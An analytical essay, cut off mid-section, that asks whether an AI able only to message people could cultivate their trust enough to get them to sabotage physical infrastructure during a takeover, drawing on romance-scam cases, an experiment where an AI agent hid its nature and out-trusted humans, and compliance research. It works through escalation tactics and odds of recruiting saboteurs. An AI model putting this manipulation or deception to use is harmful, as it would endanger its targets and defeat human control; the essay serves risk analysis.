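# How far remote cultivation can move people from emotional trust to physical sabotage

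## Cultivation, sabotage and the difference between them

Remote cultivation means winning someone's trust or affection through messages and calls, without ever meeting them, in order to ask for something later. Fraudsters use it to get money, and intelligence services use it to get secrets. Far fewer known cases end in deliberate physical damage. In AI safety, this difference bears on whether an AI system that could only talk to people might get them to carry out the physical acts it would need to take control from humans.

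In one fraud that the FBI investigated, a widow believed she had found love again with a man she knew as "Giovanni". According to the Justice Department, she cashed out her accounts and sold her home to help him. She lost the house and her life savings, and still faces taxes, fees and penalties from the sales.

Suppose instead that the widow works at a water plant, and Giovanni asks her to go in on a Sunday and disable a pump. It would cost her no money and take ten minutes, and she trusts him as much as she did when she sold the house. Most people would still expect her to refuse, or at least to ask why he wanted it done. If trust were enough, she should agree to this more readily than she agreed to sell the house.

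### Terms

Cultivation, a term from espionage, means building a person's trust or affection over time in order to ask something of them later. The person being cultivated is the target, and the person or AI system that cultivates them and makes the requests is the handler. By the time an intelligence officer asks a target to spy, the officer is fairly confident of a yes, according to *Elicitation & Recruitment*, a US Defense Security Service leaflet for staff whom foreign services might approach. Scam operations also select targets as they go. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* and found that operators drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep voicing doubts. A conversion rate, the share of people approached (or already complying) who carry out the next act, therefore means little without a count of the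 people the handler dropped earlier.

Remote-only cultivation takes place entirely by text, voice or video. Many romance scams fit this definition. The Justice Department, drawing on court documents, describes a romance scam as a confidence trick in which the fraudster feigns romantic interest, gains the victim's affection and uses that goodwill to commit fraud. In one variety, romance-baiting, the intimacy leads to a fake investment. Much traditional espionage is not remote-only, because the officer and recruit meet in person.

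*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines physical sabotage as deliberate action aimed at harming an organisation's facilities or equipment. By that definition, a worker who is tricked by a caller into wrecking a machine is not a saboteur, although CISA does count unwitting harm by insiders as an insider threat. Since the physical damage is the same in both cases, it helps to have two terms. Knowing sabotage is deliberate physical damage, or the disabling of equipment, by someone who understands that the act is harmful and unauthorised. Disguised sabotage is the same physical act by someone deceived into believing it is legitimate, harmless or helpful.

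Disguised sabotage does not require cultivation. Strangers on the telephone have persuaded people to do serious damage to buildings they thought they were saving. In 2016 a caller posing as a firefighter told staff at a restaurant in Coon Rapids, Minnesota, that the building might explode, and the manager and employees smashed all the ground-floor windows to prevent it. The Associated Press' *Prank Call Prompts Minnesota Burger King Workers To Smash Windows* lists similar calls in other states. One in Oklahoma led to an estimated $10,000 of damage. Another in California led to $35,000 of damage, and a manager there also rammed his car into the building. In Tucson, Arizona, however, several calls to one chain fooled workers at only one store.

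### Six requests in order of difficulty

A handler's requests, roughly from easiest to hardest, are for money, information, small favours, misuse of access, damage to property and violence. The table shows how these requests typically differ from the target's perspective.

| Request | Does it look harmful to the target? | Who is hurt | Risk to the target | Undoing or hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
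| Money | Seldom; it looks like help or an investment | The target | Ruin, but little risk of arrest | Easy to hide, hard to recover |
| Information | Sometimes; plainly so if it is secret | An employer or a state, at a distance | Anything from nothing to years in prison | Easy to hide, impossible to take back |
| A small favour | Seldom | Often nobody, or strangers out of sight | Usually slight; prosecution if the favour is moving stolen money | Usually easy to stop |
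| Misuse of access | Usually; it breaks a rule the target knows | An employer and colleagues | Dismissal or prosecution | Often reversible; records may expose it |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless a story disguises it | The owner, perhaps bystanders | Arrest or injury | Hard to hide, costly to repair |
| Violence | Yes | A person, often face to face | Long imprisonment, injury or death | Often impossible to undo |

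The order is a working assumption, not the result of an experiment that put all six requests to the same people. The size of a request can disrupt the order, because a life's savings is much more to ask for than one broken window. Disguising a request disrupts it more, as the restaurant calls show. The order is most plausible for requests of similar size that the target understands.

### What changes along the way

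Transferring money and disabling a pump differ in what the target knows, who is hurt, what the target risks, and whether the act can be undone or hidden.

*Money Mules*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), sorts people who move stolen money for criminals into three grades by how much they know. Unwitting mules believe they are helping a romantic partner or an employer. Witting mules ignore warning signs, sometimes after their own bank has cautioned them. Complicit mules know what they are part of. The middle grade makes it hard to separate knowing from disguised sabotage neatly, because a technician could also half-suspect a request and choose not to look into it. According to IC3, witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones.

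Laura Kowal's case shows how hard the grades can be to tell apart from outside. Scammers drained her savings, and by the second year "Frank", her online contact, was telling her how to set up fake companies and bank accounts to move money. CBS News describes victims like her as unwitting co-conspirators. Her daughter believes that Kowal had realised it was a scam and that the scammers drew her in when she tried to get out. If her daughter is right, Kowal kept complying for some reason other than trust.

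What helpers know also matters in law. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that if an AI agent hired people through online labour platforms to carry out one piece of a crime, their liability would probably depend on what they knew, under the innocent agent principle. A handler who keeps the target ignorant therefore removes the moral objection and some of the target's legal risk.

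A widow who gives her savings to an online lover may be foolish, but the money is hers and she wrongs no one else by giving it away. The lover's apparent need can even make the sacrifice feel generous. Sabotaging a water pump damages someone else's property and can harm the people who drink the water. Money laundering also harms other people, but they are strangers the mule never sees.

The risk of arrest or injury can even push a target towards paying. A retired teacher in Tennessee believed he was in a relationship with a celebrity. The scammers then posed as former senior law-enforcement officials and told him that he was under investigation and could pay to end it. He sent five cheques totalling $86,900, his entire life savings, the Justice Department reported. Paying seemed safe to him, whereas someone whom a handler asks to disable a pump can safely refuse and may go to prison for complying.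 For mules the danger is often milder than it sounds, at least at first. In one enforcement campaign, US agencies served about 2,970 letters warning people that their actions were helping fraudsters. The Justice Department noted that many mules begin as victims of romance or lottery scams.

The last difference is whether the act can be undone or hidden. A victim can hide a money transfer from her family for months, and if she thinks of it as a loan or an investment, she can expect the money back. Copying a secret leaves the original in place, so the loss may go unnoticed. A sabotaged pump that stops running soon attracts attention, and investigators will start with the people who had access to it.

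These four things need not occur together, as the case of David Slater shows. Slater, a retired army lieutenant colonel of 64, worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command and held a Top Secret clearance. *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, an account by the US Air Force's investigators (AFOSI), reports that between February and April 2022 he passed information classified as Secret to someone on a foreign dating platform. According to the Justice Department, the contact called him her "secret informant love", and the information included material on military targets and on Russian capabilities in Ukraine. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and the court sentenced him to 70 months in prison and a $25,000 fine. Given his career, he almost certainly knew that this was forbidden and dangerous to him. But he did not have to see anyone hurt, and the leak left no visible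 trace at his workplace. So knowledge and legal risk do not by themselves stop a cultivated target. If it really is harder to get people to commit sabotage knowingly, the visible damage and the nearness of the people harmed may account for much of the difference.

### Why the question arises for AI

An AI without robots needs people to carry out physical tasks. A power switch or a locked facility is a chokepoint if an AI could get past it only through a human. Writers on AI risk disagree about how many helpers a takeover would require, but an AI that can talk to people is clearly not confined to its servers. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists paying, blackmailing, tricking and asking people as ways for an AI to get help. It adds that an AI could also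 take control of robots, which would reduce its need for people. AI agents can already hire people on a small scale. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform where they post jobs such as taking a photograph or tasting a food product, though some users call the site a scam. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) revisits an early test in which the model GPT-4 got a human to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Press reports presented this as spontaneous, but researchers had given the model heavy support. The same work concludes that an AI in contact with humans could have tremendous power if it can convince them to act on its behalf, but whether it can do so is the point at issue. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA's revised insider-threat guide of September 2026 also covers AI used to manipulate or deceive.

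### The argument in numbered premises

The case for thinking that remote cultivation would not get an AI very far runs as follows.

1. Trust that a handler obtains remotely yields money and information.
2. Knowing sabotage needs something that trust does not supply.
3. Small steps do not close the gap.
4. A takeover needs knowing sabotage by particular people.
5. So remote cultivation is a weak route to takeover.

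Premise 1 is a useful concession because it rules out the simple explanation that online trust is shallow. It seems to hold for AI handlers when the requests are easy. In a week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers complied more often with a language model than with human partners, though the request was only to install a harmless app.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, so its defenders need to explain what the missing ingredient is. It could be grievance, since CISA observes that many malicious insiders want to get even over a missed promotion or a dismissal, or it could be conviction, payment or fear. CISA also says that outsiders frequently recruit insiders for fraud, theft of intellectual property and espionage. Sabotage's absence from that list may seem to support the premise, but it may only reflect what recruiters want, since a scammer gains nothing from damaging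 equipment. If handlers hardly ever ask for sabotage, its rarity tells us little about what their targets would do when asked. The relevant evidence is from cases in which a handler did ask.

Premise 3 concerns gradual approaches. Two psychological effects might lead a target from a harmless favour to a harmful one. In the foot-in-the-door effect, people agree more often to a large request after agreeing to a small one. In escalation of commitment, people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. IC3's remark that people who knowingly act as money mules usually started unknowingly counts somewhat against the premise. However, the remark is about moving money, where the tenth transfer is much like the first, whereas disabling a pump is unlike anything the target has done before.

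Premise 4 makes two claims, and either could fail. If disguised sabotage would be enough, the target's reluctance to cause harm hardly matters. If anyone could do the damage, a handler could make up for a low conversion rate by cultivating more people. At an invented rate of one in a thousand, a handler who cultivates a thousand people, each deciding independently, has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000). If only five people can reach the switch, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. Cultivating more people also leads to more balking, which means refusing, stalling, abandoning or reporting a request after complying with earlier ones. If one target in a hundred went to the police, a handler with a thousand targets would face about ten reports.

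The conclusion applies only to cultivation. An AI that paid, blackmailed or threatened people, or found people who already wanted the damage done, would be relying on motives other than trust. Those methods could work even if all five statements were true.

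## Money, information and small favours

There is plenty of evidence that people hand over money to those they have come to trust remotely. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 23,159 complaints about romance and confidence fraud in 2025 and reported losing $929.3 million. Investment fraud accounted for another 72,984 complaints and $8.65 billion. Reported losses rose from 2024 by about 38 per cent for romance fraud and 32 per cent for investment fraud. The average loss per complaint was about $40,000 for romance fraud and $118,500 for investment fraud, although a few very large losses probably raise both averages.

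Romance-baiting spans the two categories, so neither total measures it separately. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of the 2025 losses to cryptocurrency investment scams, which it describes as long-term scams that use psychological manipulation. But some of those victims first responded to an advertisement, so the figure does not measure losses from cultivation alone.

The totals also leave out people who ignored the first message or stopped replying after a month, so nobody can calculate a conversion rate from them. They show that handlers who approach very large numbers of people find tens of thousands a year who will hand over large sums. That gives a criminal business a reliable income, but the totals are little help in estimating how likely any particular target is to pay.

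### The three stages of romance-baiting

Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. They drew on interviews with five victims and the 145 insiders mentioned earlier, who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors whom the syndicates had forced to do the work. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the sample may over-represent people who escaped or wanted to.

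In the Hook stage, operators contact strangers in bulk. Within the first few conversations they try to learn the target's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investing experience, and the team uses the answers to decide whether to continue. Targets therefore give personal information before money, and before they have much trust in the operator, because new acquaintances normally talk about these things. The military secrets David Slater sent to his online contact were a much larger thing to ask for.

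The Line stage lasts weeks or months. The operator becomes part of the target's daily routine, offers sympathy and shares an invented life story. The operator gradually brings up investing as something their character happens to be good at.

In the Sinker stage, a senior operator takes over and steers the target towards a fake investment platform. The platform displays gains, and victims can often withdraw a little money at first. Requests for money then grow, and victims come to see what they have already paid in as a reason to pay more. This continues until they run out of money or break off contact.

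In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the first two stages. Insiders told the researchers that syndicates hand the last stage only to their most skilled operators, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. If affection were enough to produce the payment, the junior operator who had won it could ask for the money. The syndicates evidently expect targets to resist at this point, so they use experienced staff and a convincing investment offer, which the target takes seriously because of the trust already built.

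The handover also means the target trusts a character, and that trust can survive a change in who is typing. Language models already help write some of the messages. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a scam that ran from start to finish without people. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models.

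### A week of messages, then one request

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could carry out the Line stage. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its wider networks. Four took part in a pilot. Of the 32 who enrolled in the main study, ten withdrew and 22 finished.

The researchers told the volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners over seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' approach. The other was an AI agent built on the language models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent paused before replying, made small typing errors and had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI. The volunteers believed both partners were human.

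Afterwards the volunteers rated both partners on three scales of trust and connection. The agent's average score across the three was higher (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap at least this large would be very unlikely if volunteers trusted both partners equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The difference in reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise, was weaker and could more easily be chance (p = 0.076). Volunteers also sent the agent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. A few suspected at some point that it was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much people would trust an agent they knew to be an AI.

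On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. The agent had said two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and it now asked the volunteer to download and review that app. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and gave a different reason. Forty-six per cent of volunteers (about ten people) did as the agent asked, compared with 18 per cent (about four) for the human partner.

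This request ranks as a small favour, and an easy one. The app was harmless, affected nobody else and could be deleted later. The partners had also introduced themselves as members of the study team, so some volunteers may have thought the request was part of the study. Even so, more than half did not install the app for the partner they trusted more. Some of them may have declined, and others may not have got round to it.

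Twenty-two people are too few to estimate either percentage precisely. Using 95 per cent Wilson intervals, the agent's true rate could be from about 27 to 65 per cent, and the human partner's from about 7 to 39 per cent. Gressel and colleagues describe the agent's compliance rate as significantly higher but report no test of the difference. The result would depend on how many volunteers complied with both partners. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the agent, an exact McNemar test, which compares paired yes-or-no answers, gives a p-value of about 0.03. With any less overlap, the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and with no overlap it is 0.18.

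There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The two apps and the reasons for installing them differed, and the human partners were not experienced scammers, as the researchers acknowledge. The percentages also exclude the ten people who withdrew, whom a real handler would have to count as failures. The finding about trust is firmer than the one about compliance. A model passed as human for a week and won at least as much trust as briefly trained people did. The compliance figures are too uncertain to extrapolate to requests for money, let alone requests to cause damage.

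### Ten minutes of conversation and a £1 bonus

A much larger experiment used real money but no cultivation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, the first three of which measured changes in political attitudes. AI systems changed people's minds more than members of the public, championship debaters or professional canvassers did.

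In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a short text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group of 1,528 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve. A second group of 1,019 people each talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The remaining 341 people, the control group, had a neutral conversation with an AI. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The typical persuasive conversation lasted ten minutes.

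Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and detected no remaining effect from either kind of conversation.

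The donors had no relationship with the AI, so the result is poor evidence for the power of emotional trust. It suggests that a handler may need little trust to obtain a small sum for a good cause. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they also rated its arguments as stronger, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. In one of the earlier experiments on attitudes, the AI's advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that its advantage there came from the amount of information it could provide.

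This request for money was very easy to agree to. Participants could lose at most a pound they had only just received, and the researchers warn that the results may differ when more is at stake. The request also fitted the participants' consciences, since most people think giving to a children's charity is good, whereas persuading someone to damage a water pump means getting them to act against their conscience.

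### The banker who stole for a scam

Most victims of romance-baiting lose their own money. Shan Hanes, the chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, also lost other people's. According to the Justice Department, he made ten wire transfers of the bank's funds to a cryptocurrency wallet between May and July 2023, for a total of $47.1 million. The bank collapsed. Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement by a bank officer, and in August 2024 a court sentenced him to 293 months in prison, more than 24 years. The official announcement of the sentence, in the Federal Reserve OIG's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024), gives the number of transfers as 11. (OIG stands for Office of Inspector General.)

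On the scale of requests, this was a very large misuse of access. The bank's investors lost about $9 million, according to the Justice Department, although the FBI later recovered around $8 million. Denoyer (2024) reported in *Former Elkhart Bank CEO Sentenced to 24 Years in Prison for Embezzlement* that prosecutors alleged Hanes had also taken money from a church and a local investment club. Some of the people he harmed were therefore in his own community. His case shows that remote handlers can succeed even when people other than the target stand to lose.

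It is less clear how much emotional trust contributed to the crime. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) classes the scheme as pig butchering, another name for romance-baiting. The trade magazine Bank Director describes the recipient as his "unseen friend". But the scammers had also promised him profits, which may have mattered more to him than the friendship.

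Those promised returns may help explain how he could do it. Bank Director's *A Dominant CEO* (2024) dates his first cryptocurrency purchases, apparently made with his own money, to several months before the transfers. If he believed in the investment, he could have thought of the bank's money as a loan he would repay before anyone missed it. This is an inference about his state of mind, and prosecutors took a harsher view. The US attorney called him "a liar and a master manipulator", according to the Justice Department. After most of the money had gone, he tried to borrow $12 million from one of his biggest farm clients, which fits either reading. He may have hoped that one more payment would release the profits, or simply wanted more money to send.

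Secrecy also helped, but it did not last long. Hanes had drawn $24 million from a credit line at another bank and $21 million from a Federal Home Loan Bank, which lends to local banks, and he schemed to conceal the losses. Bank Director reports that two weeks after he approached the farm client, and after several tense board meetings, bank officials told the authorities that Heartland was running out of cash.

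The transfers were also close to Hanes's ordinary work. Banks borrow and wire money every day, and a chief executive has the authority to order both. The Federal Reserve OIG blamed serious breakdowns in internal controls and his influence as a dominant manager. The scammers needed someone with his access and few effective checks on how he used it. A cashier deceived by the same online friend could have given them far less.

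Some of these conditions could hold for sabotage too. A technician at a water plant may switch equipment off every week, so the physical act can be as familiar as a wire transfer is to a banker. The plant may also have weak controls and nobody watching on a quiet Sunday. The hope of putting everything right is less likely to apply, because Hanes could imagine returning the money with a profit, but a technician who knowingly wrecks a pump has no comparable way to make the damage good.

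### Why paying meets so little moral resistance

Most victims of these scams believe the payment will benefit them or someone they love. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them did not know they were being scammed. One woman was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. She may have worried about the risk, but she had little reason to ask whether investing her own money was wrong.

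One victim whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed resisted for a long time because the investment looked risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution, offered reassurance and talked about the life the two of them would build together, and the victim eventually gave in. Trust works well against this kind of objection because the safety of an investment depends partly on whether the person recommending it is honest. Whether it is acceptable to damage a town's water supply does not depend on the handler's honesty in the same way, so a target can believe everything the handler says and still think the act is wrong.

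Trust would matter a great deal, though, if the handler claimed that the damage was harmless or necessary. The target would then be relying on the handler for the facts, as the investor does. If this explanation is right, cultivation should be much more useful for disguised sabotage than for knowing sabotage.

Hanes fits less well because, like Slater, he had good reason to know that he was breaking serious rules. But unlike someone who knowingly disables a pump because a handler asked for the damage, he could hope that nobody would be hurt if things went well.

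## Experiments on small first requests and sunk costs

People who think a handler could get the widow to disable the pump usually imagine that Giovanni starts with a harmless favour at the water plant, asks for slightly more each week, and mentions the pump only once she is used to saying yes and has put months into the relationship. Two well-known effects from social psychology, foot-in-the-door and escalation of commitment, seem to support this account. Premise 3 is that these effects, even if real, are too weak to carry someone from trust to sabotage.

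### A soap survey and a sign on the lawn

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance without Pressure* (1966). Their first experiment used 156 women in Palo Alto, California, picked at random from the telephone directory. A man who claimed to represent a consumers' group rang some of the women and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, they received a much larger request, to let five or six men spend two hours in their home counting and classifying household products. According to *The safe-driving sign study*, a close rereading of the paper on the blog of the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning, 52.8 per cent of the women first approached about soap agreed to the visit, compared with 22 per cent of those who heard only the large request.

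Two other groups help explain the difference. In one, women agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, and 33.3 per cent accepted the visit. In the other, women heard only a description of the organisation and its survey, and 27.8 per cent accepted. Doing a small favour seems to have mattered more than agreeing to do one or knowing who the caller was, although with about 40 women in each group, the smaller gaps could easily be chance.

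The second, more famous experiment involved 112 residents. Researchers asked some households to put a three-inch safe-driving sign in a window. Two weeks later a different researcher, who did not know what each household had heard before, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. Seventy-six per cent of these households agreed. Other households had first heard a small request about a different cause (keeping California beautiful) or a different task (signing a petition), and about 47 per cent of them agreed to the big sign. Fewer than 20 per cent of households that had heard no earlier request agreed.

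So the small request worked best when it closely resembled the large one. This could make the method hard for a handler to use, since few harmless favours resemble wrecking a machine, but some do at a water plant, where technicians routinely switch equipment off for good reasons. Freedman and Fraser also recorded only what people agreed to. They never sent the team of men to count the soap or put up the sign.

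About a third of the women in the first experiment refused to answer the soap questions, and none of them later accepted the visit. Freedman and Fraser still counted them in the results, as Macmillan Learning points out. This was the right choice for measuring persuasion. Roughly four in five of the women who answered the questions must have accepted the visit (52.8 divided by 66.7), but they were the more obliging two thirds of the group, and some of them would have accepted without the soap call.

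A small first request therefore makes some people more willing and also identifies those who were already willing. A handler who watches only the people who keep saying yes will overestimate how much the small requests persuaded them. The distinction hardly matters to a scammer, who can always approach more people, but if only five people can reach a switch and none is already willing, the small requests have to change someone's mind.

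### Why small favours work and when they backfire

In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) reviewed three decades of experiments and identified six psychological processes that a small first request can set off. The best known is self-perception, in which people work out what they are like partly from what they do. A woman who has answered a stranger's questions, for example, may conclude that she is helpful. Two others are consistency, the wish to act in line with what one did before, and commitment, the sense of being bound to a course one has started.

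The remaining processes can help or hinder the requester. Attributions are the reasons people give themselves for having agreed. Someone who agreed for money or under pressure learns nothing new about their own helpfulness. Conformity makes people less willing if they hear that most others refuse. Reactance is the urge people feel to resist when someone seems to be taking away their freedom to choose, and a second request soon after the first can provoke it. Burger argues that together these processes explain both the successes and the studies in which the effect vanished or reversed. That may be right, but six processes that pull in different directions can explain almost any result after the fact, which makes the theory less useful for predicting what a particular target will do.

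Some of the failures are instructive. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, gave some participants a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. The paid signers were less likely than unpaid ones to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they agreed less often to work on a canned-food drive. A handler who pays for early favours may get them more easily and lose some of their influence on later ones. (The payment may of course be influence enough, but then the target is working for money.)

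Timing can also reverse the effect. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied who made the second request and when. A small first favour helped if two days passed or if somebody new made the larger request. When the same person asked for more straight away, people agreed less often than those who had heard only the large request. Giovanni makes every request himself, but he has plenty of time, so he can easily avoid this mistake.

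The effect also depends on the target's personality. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) found in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* that a strong preference for consistency can enhance the effect, whereas people who care little about consistency sometimes became less willing after a first yes. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found the effect among students with a clear idea of who they were, but not among those with a less clear one. This suggests that a handler who relies on small favours may not do best with people who are unsure of themselves.

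Dolinski (2009) doubts the self-perception account altogether. Two simple studies of his showed that people normally face several requests a day, granting some and refusing others. It is hard to see why one soap survey should still shape a woman's view of herself three days later, after she has turned down a salesman and ignored a charity collector. This objection applies less to cultivation, because the handler contacts the target every day and can keep reminding her how much her help has meant.

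If self-perception does play a part, its effect depends largely on what the target comes to believe about herself. Small favours could persuade the widow that she is a helpful person, a belief at odds with cutting off a town's water. They could also persuade her that she would do anything for Giovanni. Cultivation tries to produce this devotion to a particular person, but we can learn very little about it from experiments with petitions and food drives, which bear on people's belief in their own helpfulness.

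### How much a small request adds

Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, statistically pooled the experiments available at the time in a meta-analysis. Even under the best conditions they found a small effect, a correlation of r = .17 on a scale where 0 means the first request makes no difference to the answer and 1 means it fully determines it. The technique needed a prosocial topic, such as a good cause, to work at all. It also depended on whether the requester offered an incentive with the first request, which fits the later result with the dollar. How long the requester waited between requests made no difference overall. Self-perception theory predicts that a more demanding first favour should have more influence, but Dillard and colleagues did not find this, and they judged the theory seriously flawed.

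The practical effect of a correlation of .17 depends on how likely people were to agree without the small request. A standard conversion turns the correlation into a standardised difference, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), of about 0.35, and then into an odds ratio, exp(πd/√3), of about 1.9. The small request therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.9, with the following results.

| Would agree to the large request alone | Would agree after a small request |
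|---|---|
| 50% | about 65% |
| 20% | about 32% |
| 10% | about 17% |
| 1% | about 1.9% |
| 0.1% | about 0.19% |

A charity whose appeal already succeeds half the time gains 15 more donors per hundred people, while a handler whose request succeeds once in a hundred times gains only about one more person per hundred. If five people can reach a switch and each decides independently, the chance that at least one complies nearly doubles, from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent, but remains low.

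The conversion is approximate because it assumes that a yes or no reflects an underlying willingness with a particular bell-shaped distribution. A larger problem is that the studies behind the figure did not test requests to commit crimes. People who would agree to sabotage one time in a hundred may respond more or less strongly to small steps than others do. The table assumes that the effect carries over unchanged, which nobody has established.

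Freedman and Fraser's own results imply much larger multipliers, about 4 for the home visit and more than 12 for the matching signs. But Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) report in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that later researchers have not managed to reproduce effects that large. The two repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

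Compliance also fell between the two dates, which may be part of the explanation. Macmillan Learning asks what woman today would let five or six strange men into her home because of a phone call. If almost everyone refuses, a technique that multiplies small odds will produce few extra visits, and a study of ordinary size will miss them. Not all classic techniques of this kind have faded. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester first asks for something so large that people refuse, then makes the smaller request they intended all along. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that a close repeat of that experiment with 410 people in Cologne almost exactly matched the results from 45 years earlier.

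### Good deeds, bad deeds and what follows them

In foot-in-the-door experiments, the small act and the large one are usually both good. A person drawn into sabotage would have to move from good acts to bad ones, or from minor wrongs to serious ones. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) examined these other combinations in two meta-analyses.

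The first meta-analysis covers 217 results from 31,242 participants who began by doing, recalling or imagining something good. A good act reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, where the effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59), somewhat larger than Dillard and colleagues' estimate. But when experimenters measured bad behaviour, people who had begun with something good behaved slightly worse than the control group, by 0.25 standard deviations (0.16 to 0.44). Psychologists call this moral licensing, in which people who have been good allow themselves a lapse.

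Licensing is a concern for premise 3 because it suggests that the widow's harmless favours could make a harmful one a little easier. By the same conversion as before, it would multiply the odds by about 1.6, taking a 1 per cent chance to 1.6 per cent, though the true effect may be smaller. In one early licensing study, people who had rejected prejudiced statements later showed more bias in an imaginary hiring decision. The effect was 0.87 standard deviations, but Ferguson and colleagues note that a large multi-site replication found 0.15. They also cite a reanalysis of earlier meta-analyses which suggests that the average effect could be close to zero after correction for unpublished failures.

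The second meta-analysis, of 132 results from 14,443 participants, looks at what people do after a bad act, so it bears more directly on the idea that one breach of the rules leads to the next. The only reliable effect was that people who had begun with something bad did more good afterwards, by 0.27 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.37), as if to make up for it. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency towards further bad behaviour under any of the conditions they examined.

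This is good evidence that a small wrong does not by itself make most people ready to commit another. It is weaker evidence about handlers, because a handler who has got a technician to break one rule can threaten to tell the plant, and nobody in the laboratory has that kind of leverage over the participants. The technician may feel guilty, want to make amends, and still comply out of fear. Laura Kowal may have been in a similar position, if her daughter is right that her mother realised the truth and the scammers drew her further in.

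Researchers have seldom tried foot-in-the-door on requests that are plainly wrong. Nicolas Guéguen worked on two French field experiments that did. On a street in Bordeaux, a man asked 74 passers-by to hold his stepladder while he unscrewed a road sign to take home. When he first had them answer a short opinion poll, agreement rose from 37.5 to 70.6 per cent among men but fell from 55 to 14.3 per cent among women. Overall, the poll made no significant difference. In the other experiment, a 12-year-old boy asked 160 adults in a bookshop to buy him an adults-only magazine. When he first asked them to get it down from a high shelf, 21.3 per cent went on to buy it, compared with 6.3 per cent otherwise, and the increase was clear only among men.

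Of the 36 people who heard no earlier request, 17 agreed to help a stranger steal the road sign. That would be striking if the figures were sound, but the groups of men and women were tiny, and there are reasons to be cautious about Guéguen's findings on compliance. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) describes a journal notice that cited implausible methods, a lack of ethics approval, and data that were implausible or incorrectly analysed. Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024) covers another journal's concerns about the reliability and replicability of four articles. These notices concern particular papers and do not show that the rest are wrong.

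*Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), another Guéguen study, is the closest match to remote-only contact, but the same caution applies. It invited 1,008 people from email lists to visit a charity's website. Visitors who were first asked to sign a petition were more willing to donate than those who went straight to the appeal. Nobody spoke to them, so the technique may not need a human voice. Here again, though, the request was for a good cause.

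### Paying more because one has already paid

Escalation of commitment might lead a target further than small favours do, because the target has so much to lose by the later stages of a scam. The classic experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company. Some of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. The students then saw figures showing that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

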